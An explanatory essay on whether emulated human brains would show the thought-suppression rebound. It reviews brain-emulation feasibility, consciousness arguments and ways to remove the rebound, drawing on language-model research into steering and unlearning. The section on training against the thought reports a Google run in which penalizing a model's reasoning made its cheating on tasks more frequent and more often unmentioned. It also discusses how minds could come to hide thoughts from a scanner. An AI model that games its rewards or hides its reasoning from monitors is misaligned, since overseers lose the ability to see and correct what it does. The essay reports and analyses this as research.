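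The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a mouse model with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses that ran on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025. But a large simulation isn't necessarily an accurate copy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, so even a model of a worm is hard to check against a living worm.

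In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that a model of the fly's brain sends signals through a few selected neurons to separate programs that move the body. The company acknowledges that learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

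A complete map of the male fly's central nervous system followed in September (Google Research, *A connectomics milestone*), and hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that these demonstrations don't mean anyone has uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, and the fly playing Beat Saber had learned only one track.

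Scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades, according to the Allen Institute. Cost is one obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

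### The argument for inheritance

Nobody can yet test an emulated person for a rebound, but there is a simple argument that one would have it:

1. The rebound arises from how the processes in a person's brain are organized.
2. A faithful emulation copies that organization.
3. So a faithful emulation has the rebound, at whatever size the person has it.

The builders wouldn't need to know about the rebound to reproduce it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulation needs only the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which they change from moment to moment. If rhythms across many neurons matter for combining information, for example, a correct model of the neurons will produce those rhythms without anyone programming them. It would produce a tendency to return to suppressed thoughts in the same way.

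The first premise doesn't depend on Wegner's explanation being right. The other explanations, such as reminders and inferred desire, also rely on processes in the brain, so an emulation would copy whichever processes actually cause the rebound.

The rebound also depends on circumstances. In the 1991 slide experiment, it was weaker when people saw different slides after suppressing a thought. An emulated person whose virtual room changed after suppression might also rebound less, even with exactly the same brain. A more accurate premise is that the brain's organization makes a rebound likely in some circumstances.

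The size of the effect would also depend on whose brain was emulated. The penalty in Myers and Wells's experiment mainly affected students with many obsessional symptoms. The human average would be a poor guide to the effect in an emulation of one particular worrier.

### How much detail a copy needs

The second premise depends on what "faithful" means. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most experts at their 2007 workshop thought an emulation would need detail somewhere between level 4, a network of firing neurons, and level 6, which adds ion channels, voltages and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought it might need details of protein complexes, at least at first.

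They all assumed that below some level the details stop mattering, just as a programmer can ignore the electric currents in a chip. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation won't work if the brain has no such level. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the level of detail needed as an unresolved question.

An emulation probably needs less detail to show a rebound than to preserve a lifetime of memory, because experimenters have measured the rebound only over several minutes. It could leave out the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week, but it may need synapses that change in strength. With fixed synapses, an emulated person might keep a thought of a bear in mind through ongoing neural activity, but they couldn't learn to associate a lamp with the bear or remember a conversation for long. If learning such associations causes the rebound, they wouldn't have one.

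The second premise could become true by definition, because if an emulation showed no rebound, a defender of the premise could always reply that it wasn't faithful. To avoid this, the builders would have to check whether the copy is faithful in other ways, such as in its memories, reaction times and responses to stimulation, before giving it the white-bear procedure.

That test could be better controlled than any experiment on humans. Researchers could save an emulated person's state and run it a hundred times with an instruction to suppress thoughts of the bear and a hundred times with only a passing mention of it. They would then let each copy think about anything and count how often it thought of the bear. All the copies would start as the same person in the same mood, so researchers wouldn't need to average out differences between people, as psychologists do by recruiting hundreds of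 participants. Random noise would still make the runs differ, and the result would apply to only one person.

### Fatigue, stress and a missing body

A brain in a body also responds to hormones, blood sugar and lack of sleep. Maps of the brain's wiring have generally left out its interactions with the rest of the body, though a 2026 fly map includes them, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*. Sandberg and Bostrom think the chemicals that adjust the activity of neurons are probably crucial, because they affect mood, learning and perception. They expect a model of body chemistry to be fairly simple compared with the brain, since it involves perhaps 2,500 substances whose levels mostly change slowly.

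Suppression might be easier if the emulation left out fatigue, because the emulated person could keep finding distractions for longer. But fatigue is only one source of cognitive load. Remembering nine digits, as some students in Wallaert and colleagues' study did, would take up an emulated person's attention too.

A poor copy of the body could even add to the mental load by giving the emulated person other problems to think about. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. They also suggest that an emulated brain connected to a generic spinal cord might be essentially paralyzed for months of subjective time while it learned to use it.

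If an emulation leaves out some chemistry, the rebound could also appear in thoughts but not in behavior. Smokers in Erskine and colleagues' study smoked more after a week of suppressing thoughts about smoking, possibly because they were short of nicotine. An emulated smoker with no simulated nicotine might think about cigarettes more but have no physical reason to make up for the ones they had missed.

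### If the human effect is close to zero

The argument for inheritance doesn't establish how large the rebound is. In the pooled human studies it was small, and no reliable rebound remained after correction for small-study bias. If the true effect in humans is zero, a perfect copy of a human brain would have no rebound either, and the best-known form of the white-bear problem would disappear for digital minds as well.

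An emulated person would still inherit the better-supported effects. They would probably find a suppressed thought more accessible when they were mentally busy. Like people in think/no-think experiments, they might also become slightly worse at recalling memories they had repeatedly blocked. So if suppression causes them trouble, it will more likely do so while they are suppressing the thought than after they stop.

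### What a scanner would add

Sandberg and Bostrom's design already includes software outside the emulated mind that collects diagnostic information, so a scanner would have an obvious place to run. A silent scanner shouldn't bring a thought back, so any effect on the emulated person would have to come from what they know or fear about the scanner, or from what it tells them. Nobody has observed such an effect in an emulated human, so the effects below are inferences from experiments on people.

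A penalty would give an emulated person a reason to watch their own thoughts. Myers and Wells's results suggest that this would increase intrusions in some people, but they don't show the effect of being watched without a penalty.

Worry about the penalty could also act as a cognitive load. If worry takes up attention the way remembering nine digits does, a threat would make the forbidden thought harder to avoid when having it had the worst consequences. The digit experiment gives this some indirect support, since the heavier load made little difference when students had permission to fail, and a penalty is the opposite of permission. But nobody has shown that worry has the same effect as remembering digits, and students with few obsessional symptoms tried harder under Myers and Wells's penalty without having many more intrusions.

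Feedback is a more direct problem, because a message reading "white bear detected" names the forbidden thought again. Anderson and Huddleston raised the same objection to the original white-bear instruction. A tone with no words might work better at first, but after a few alarms the emulated person would learn what it meant, and it would remind them of the bear, as the slides did in the 1991 experiment.

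A reliable scanner could also have the opposite effect and let a person stop watching for the thought. An emulated person who wanted help noticing a thought might leave that to the scanner, much as Roper and Rachman's patients may have relied on the experimenter in the room.

This relief seems unlikely if the scanner's findings lead to punishment. Once the scanner detects a thought, it is too late to avoid the penalty, so the person still has a reason to catch the thought earlier. Better accuracy would spare them punishment for thoughts they never had, but it wouldn't remove that reason. Whether a scanner replaces self-watching or encourages it may therefore depend more on what happens after a detection than on the scanner's accuracy.

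### Sixty flags an hour

Suppose an emulated person doing their best not to think of the bear still thought of it about once a minute, as people do when they think aloud in the laboratory. A scanner that detected the thought every time would flag them about 60 times an hour.

Feedback could increase the number. Suppose each flag reminds the person of the bear strongly enough to cause another thought with probability *p*, and the scanner flags that thought too. The expected total is then:

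flags per hour = 60 × (1 + *p* + *p*² + ...) = 60 / (1 − *p*)

There would be 80 flags if *p* were 0.25 and 120 if it were 0.5. As *p* approached 1, each alarm would almost always set off the next. Nobody has measured *p* in people, and it would probably fall as they got used to the alarms.

The starting rate is also uncertain. Students in Wallaert and colleagues' study, under the standard instruction and the lighter load, reported about 38 bear thoughts an hour. In Mitchell and colleagues' brain-imaging study, the rate was 213 an hour.

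All these figures come from short sessions in which people had just heard the instruction and had little else to do. They also had to keep reporting their thoughts, which reminded them of the task. An emulated person absorbed in a job might go hours without thinking of a bear. Thoughts of the bear also became less frequent during at least one laboratory session. If the rate started at one a minute and halved every ten minutes, the scanner would raise only about 14 flags in the first hour and almost none in the second.

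The hour needs defining, because an hour for the emulated person may not be an hour for the operators. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that early emulations may run more slowly than brains because of limited computing power. At a tenth of normal speed, 60 flags in an hour of the person's experience would reach the operators over ten hours.

### Whether it would suffer

An emulated person flagged sixty times an hour might find it merely tedious if nothing happened after a flag. Another might have the forbidden thought once a month and dread it the rest of the time. In Purdon and Clark's experiment, too, suppression could increase people's discomfort without increasing their intrusive thoughts.

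An emulation that reproduced a particular person's memories, skills and behavior would presumably show that person's rebound, but it might not feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom treat conscious experience as a separate test of success and leave open the philosophical question of whether an emulation would have it.

An argument by the philosopher David Chalmers implies that an emulated brain would have the rebound. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person's behavior never changes, because each chip responds exactly as the neuron did. If the final system felt nothing, the person's experience would have to vanish suddenly with a single chip or fade along the way. A person whose experience was fading would still sincerely describe vivid colors or severe pain while feeling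 hardly anything, even though their reasoning was intact. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that experience depends on how a system is organized, whatever its parts are made of.

On this view, an emulated person organized like someone who dreads the next alarm would feel that dread. But the principle alone doesn't guarantee that a computer can have the right organization. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to be organized in the way consciousness requires.

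John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program can't be enough for a mind. A simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and in Searle's view a simulated brain doesn't think or feel either. He held that a program manipulates symbols according to rules, while a brain produces experience through its biological powers. Someone who accepts Chalmers's argument can reply that thinking may be more like arithmetic than rain, since a simulated calculation still gives a real answer, though this reply is less convincing for pain.

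The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar conclusion for another reason. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole. An emulation's consciousness would therefore depend on the computer's hardware, and an ordinary computer's circuits are connected very differently from a brain's, whatever software they run. The same emulation might feel nothing on such a computer but a great deal on hardware wired like a brain.

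Whether Searle or Chalmers is right, an emulated person would report the same intrusions and beg just as hard for someone to turn off the scanner, so observers couldn't tell who is right by listening. Operators who grant the request lose only some monitoring if Searle is right, but those who refuse it may be tormenting someone if Chalmers is right.

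## Ways to remove the rebound and what each would cost

Turning off the scanner might not stop the thought of the bear from returning to an emulated person. They could keep watching their own thoughts out of habit, and the objects around them might still remind them of the bear. To remove the rebound, an operator would have to change how the person controls their thoughts, what they can think, or what anyone demands of them.

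Nobody has tried to remove the rebound in an emulated human, so everything below about emulations is inferred from experiments on people and language models. The human rebound may be close to zero, in which case any option with a definite drawback would not be worth using to remove it. Some options could still help with a better-supported problem, which is that suppressed thoughts become more accessible when people are mentally busy.

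### Leaving the watching to a scanner

If Wegner was right, switching off the monitoring process would remove the rebound, as it does in the toy model. But it wouldn't stop a person from associating a lamp with the bear, so any rebound caused by learned reminders would remain.

When the internal monitor detects the thought, it also restarts the search for distractions, which a silent scanner can't do. Without the monitor, an emulated person could drift into thinking about bears and continue until something else caught their attention. They might have fewer bear thoughts but spend more time on them, since two one-minute thoughts take longer than ten three-second ones.

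The scanner would have to send a signal to restart the search, and any signal the person noticed could remind them of the thought. In an emulation, the signal could in principle go straight to the processes that look for distractions without the person noticing, but someone would first have to find those processes.

There is little human evidence on what losing the monitor would do. Luria's patients with frontal-lobe damage suggest that it could leave people generally unable to notice their own mistakes, but their damage was too widespread to show the effect of losing only the monitor. Mitchell and colleagues' scans point to a smaller region, the anterior cingulate cortex. If it is part of the monitor, people with damage only there should rebound less and miss more of their lapses. Testing this would require an indirect measure of bear thoughts, because people can't report lapses they miss.

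McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked a model to explain everyday things, such as how to calculate a probability, while adding the pattern for an unrelated concept, such as body positions, to its activations. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes began writing about standing and sitting, broke off to say it had made a mistake, and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. Without the added pattern, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

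The team then looked for features associated with self-correction, where a feature is a pattern that a separate network has learned to detect in the model's activations. Setting 26 of these features to zero reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%. Disabling randomly chosen comparable features did not reduce successful corrections. The quality of first attempts hardly changed, so the model lost some of its ability to correct itself but little else that the team measured.

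McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a monitor, since about half of these features were more active when the text was on topic. The model could also catch the error without one, from the text alone. When the researchers gave it an off-topic opening as ordinary text, with nothing added to its activations, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% in the matching steered responses. An emulated person without an internal monitor might likewise catch a lapse in something they said, but not in an unspoken thought.

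### Making suppression easier

Reducing cognitive load should make suppression work better, but it wouldn't prevent a rebound once suppression stopped. Wallaert and colleagues' experiment and the pooled studies provide fairly good evidence in humans that lower load helps suppression.

The operators of an emulation could reduce the load in ways that people can't, such as by leaving out fatigue or running the emulated person faster than the people around them. In Wegner's sentence-completion experiment, suppression backfired only when people had to answer immediately. An emulated person running at ten times normal speed would have ten seconds to think for every second that passed for others. This would take roughly ten times as much computation per second of outside time, and it wouldn't help with other kinds of load, such as worry.

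A fixed distractor, such as a red Volkswagen, should leave fewer learned reminders of the suppressed thought than switching among many distractors. But the car could become a reminder too, and a person who keeps thinking about the car has less attention for anything else.

Language models also seem to do better when told what to aim for than when told what to avoid. Peng and colleagues trained models on reasoning written from an outline, and the most refined version of this method scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than training on reasoning written under a ban. But the task was to hide an answer rather than to avoid a thought.

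Stopping the thought from arriving would be better still. The person would then have no intrusion to reject, mistake for a wish, or strengthen by having it. Fradkin and Eldar found that people manage this only partly. Think/no-think experiments suggest that practice helps, but blocking a memory also impairs memory for whatever else happens at the time, an effect called the amnesic shadow. An emulated person who blocked a thought every minute might remember less of their working day.

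### Erasing the concept

Completely erasing a mind's representation of white bears would remove every proposed cause of the rebound, because the mind would have nothing to watch for or be reminded of.

Deleting the concept would also remove the ability to obey the ban. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that a language model has to represent a concept to suppress it. It also needs the concept to recognize the thing or follow any other rule about it. A security guard who had lost the concept of a gun would never think about guns, but wouldn't recognize one on the X-ray screen and would let it through.

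The concept's boundary is also hard to define. Someone who has lost "white bear" but kept "white" and "bear" could combine the two on hearing about a pale animal in the Arctic. To prevent that, the operators would have to erase the concept of bears in general, and then perhaps those of other large animals that could take their place.

Experimenters can't erase a concept from a person. The closest they have come is suppression-induced forgetting, but the effect is slight, and people still know what the suppressed words mean.

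Researchers can go much further with language models by training them to lose selected material, usually because it is private, copyrighted or dangerous. This is called machine unlearning. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how far the damage from unlearning spreads. They made 100 sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and had two models unlearn each set separately. In one test, they gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions before and after unlearning by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the chosen text.

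| Subject of the questions | Correct before | Correct after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Other passages on the same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Different subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

The model lost about one point on unrelated subjects for every three it lost on the target. It still answered half of the target questions correctly, though some of those answers must have been guesses. Two gentler methods did much less damage elsewhere but also had much less effect on the target.

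The problem is worst when the same knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several recent benchmarks on which standard methods struggled to suppress dangerous answers without damaging closely related harmless skills.

Information may also remain in a model after unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then trained it further on one of two harmless sets of questions and tested whether it could again give the ten authors' full names.

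One set asked about the same ten authors, for instance where a particular author was born, so it contained their names. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same kind of sentence as the test questions. The second set brought back more of the forgotten names, and with one unlearning method it brought back all of them.

The model couldn't have learned these names from questions about other people, so the names must still have been in the network. Unlearning had only made them hard to reach. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the material in many ways before unlearning made it much less likely to return.

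The names only returned toward their original level, so this isn't a rebound, though it resembles a suppressed thought coming back. These experiments also removed particular facts, whereas an emulated person's concept of a bear would be connected to far more of what they know. An emulated person would keep learning, so ordinary experience might undo the erasure, as further training did in the model.

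### Holding the thought down from outside

Instead of erasing a concept, researchers can interfere with it whenever it appears. In activation steering, they add a pattern to a model's activations, or subtract one, while the model is running. To remove the bear, they could subtract exactly as much of the bear pattern as they find:

new activations = old activations − concept strength × concept direction

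Suppose the bear has a strength of 5, and the directions for snow and bears overlap by 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. Removing the bear then unintentionally lowers the strength of snow by 5 × 0.6 = 3.

Steering is appealing for an emulated person because it takes no effort and they wouldn't have to know about it. Someone who doesn't know that a thought is forbidden has no reason to watch for it, look for distractions or resent the ban. But the operators would then be secretly editing a person's thoughts, which many people would consider worse than a few unwanted thoughts. None of the human experiments described earlier suppressed a thought's pattern in this way, so the evidence comes from language models.

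The side effects of activation steering go well beyond simple overlap. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models toward one behavior at a time, such as being thorough, and scored the results on 67 behaviors. Steering one behavior significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction.

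Steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Overlap between the two directions can't explain this difference, because the overlap is the same in both cases. Overlap explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, so an operator who checked only for it would miss most of them. Before doing any steering, Ong and colleagues could correctly predict whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases.

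Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including ordinary written instructions, on two Gemma models. Every steering method that put more of the intended concept into the responses than the best instructions did also caused more damage overall. On the smaller model, the most effective steering method raised the concept's score by 1.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.96 for the instructions, but it lowered the relevance of the responses by 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the instructions. These results are for adding concepts, and removing one may do more or less harm.

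The damage also depends on the method and the target. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that rotating the activations mostly preserved benchmark scores, except in one small model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's abilities when steering toward compassion, but lowered its score on a general knowledge test by 16 points when steering toward honesty. The method's dividing line for honesty put ordinary text on the wrong side, so the method kept correcting text that didn't need it. An emulated person would have the same problem if a scanner triggered steering at every false alarm.

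A mind may also resist an unwanted pattern while it is still in place, as the model did in the restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed. After a restart, the model's text scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 when the researchers replaced the model's correction with on-topic text of the same length, and 8.7 with no such help. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

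This resistance could undo steering meant to suppress a thought, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. The added patterns interfered with the model's task, whereas removing the thought of the bear would help someone trying to write about dinner. Resistance seems more likely when the task needs the missing concept, such as planning a trip to the Arctic. It is also unknown whether the thought would return to its usual level or exceed it when the steering stopped.

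### Going back to an earlier copy

An emulation's operators could save a copy of the person before the ban and restore it afterward. The thought of the bear would no longer be unusually accessible, and the restored person would have no association between the lamp and the bear, no suspicion that they secretly want to think about bears, and no resentment of the ban.

A digital mind restored from a copy saved before the ban would also lose everything else they had learned since. Someone saved at nine in the morning and restored at five in the afternoon would lose that day's work and conversations. They wouldn't remember the ban either, so operators who still wanted it would have to impose it again, and the process would start over. Restoring a copy therefore makes sense only for a ban that has ended.

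It may also harm someone, because if emulated people have experiences that matter, deleting the version that lived through the day might be a kind of death. Keeping both versions avoids this, but the later one still has the rebound. The operators could instead try to reset only the synapses that link the lamp to the bear, but those synapses probably contribute to other memories, which the reset could damage.

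For a language model, the equivalent is to restart the conversation from just before the ban, and the user loses only what was said after that point.

People can't restore themselves from a saved copy, but they can leave the room, which should help if surroundings act as reminders, as the 1991 slide experiment suggested. An emulated person's virtual room would be easy to change. Waiting might also be enough, and it would be strange to erase a day of someone's life to stop a rebound that might pass within minutes.

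### Training against the thought

Training could change the mind so that the thought no longer came up, whereas a ban leaves the mind unchanged and requires it to suppress the thought. But if the training penalizes every detected instance of the thought, the mind can also avoid the penalty by having the thought in a form that the detector misses.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*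 (Cheng, 2026).

If 26% more signs of cheating means 26% more cheating, we can work out roughly what changed. For every 100 cases of cheating at the start, there would be 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, open cheating fell by only about 10%, while silent cheating quadrupled. Cheating-related words fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about its cheating when it cheated openly.

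The penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, because in a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning it about as often as before. It is less clear that the penalty caused the extra cheating, since models can learn to cheat more during ordinary training. The penalized run was also small and did not contribute to any released model.

The cheating continued, and some of it moved out of the reasoning that the penalty covered. This isn't a rebound, because nobody lifted the penalty and then saw the thought come back.

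Training directly against a scanner could do the same to an emulated person. Their brain might come to represent the bear in a way the scanner couldn't detect, even if the person didn't intend to hide anything. The operators would see fewer flags and might conclude that the training had worked. But they could no longer use the scanner to detect that thought, which matters much more if the thought is a plan to hurt someone than if it is about a bear.

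In people, a penalty can also have the opposite effect, as it did for the students with many obsessional symptoms in Myers and Wells's experiment. Those students knew which thought was dangerous and had only four minutes to adapt, so the experiment is weak evidence about slow training outside awareness. A closer test would use decoded neurofeedback to train people away from a pattern of brain activity, then check with a second, independent decoder whether the thought had gone or only changed form.

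### Letting the thought pass

The operators could also stop forbidding the thought and judge the person only by the person's actions. Acceptance-based therapies take this approach, teaching patients to notice an unwanted thought and let it pass without arguing with it or acting on it.

Not trying to suppress the thought removes the reason to watch for it, the order that someone might want to defy, and the failures they might take as evidence of a secret wish. Reminders that the person has already learned would remain, but no new ones should form.

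Trinder and Salkovskis's four-day study and Wallaert and colleagues' experiment with permission to fail offer encouraging but indirect human evidence for this approach, since neither tested for a rebound. In exposure therapy, patients go further than accepting the thought and deliberately bring it on.

Giving up suppression would take away the relief that some people report from it, including Rassin's volunteers and those who practiced blocking their fears during the pandemic. For them, permission to have the thought might work better than advice to stop avoiding it.

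For language models, leaving thoughts alone also keeps them readable. Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accidental run as an example of why. A developer who wants to know what a model is planning has to accept reading some thoughts they would rather it didn't have.

The drawbacks of judging actions instead of thoughts depend on what the ban was for. A ban on thinking about white bears protects nobody, so nothing is lost by dropping it. If the ban is on planning an attack, operators who wait for an action may have no time left to stop it. They could investigate plans the scanner flags without punishing the thought, but if the investigation is unpleasant enough, the person will start watching their own thoughts again. Judging actions offers no protection against a hostile scanner looking for a password, because thinking of the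 password reveals it.

### The options compared

The ratings below cover only people and language models, because there is no direct evidence for emulated humans. If an option has several parts, each part is listed separately.

| Option | Causes of the return it removes | Main cost | Evidence from people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the internal monitor with a scanner | Monitoring, but not learned reminders | Noticing one's own lapses | Weak: patients with widespread brain damage | Weak: disabling 26 features reduced self-correction |
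| Reduce cognitive load | None after suppression; fewer failures during it | Time, or computing power for an emulation | Moderate | None on suppression |
| Use a fixed distractor | Some learned reminders | Narrower attention | Weak: one early experiment on later thoughts | Moderate, but for hiding an answer |
| Block the thought before it arrives | Intrusions, and whatever they lead to | Effort, and poorer memory for other events | Moderate for forgetting, weak for rebound | None |
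| Erase the concept | All, if the erasure is complete | Recognition, rule-following and related knowledge | None | Strong that damage spreads and erased facts can return |
| Steer the thought away | Probably all, while it lasts and if the person doesn't know | Side effects, and secret control of someone's mind | None | Strong for side effects, weak for keeping a thought away |
| Restore an earlier copy | All those that arose after the copy | Everything else learned since, and perhaps a life | None | Follows from how the models work |
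| Train against the thought | All, if the thought really disappears | The ability to detect the thought | Weak: a penalty increased intrusions in some people | Weak: one small run in which cheating became more hidden |
| Judge only actions | Monitoring, reactance and inferred desire | Whatever the ban was meant to prevent | Moderate for fewer intrusions, none for rebound | Weak: the same small run |
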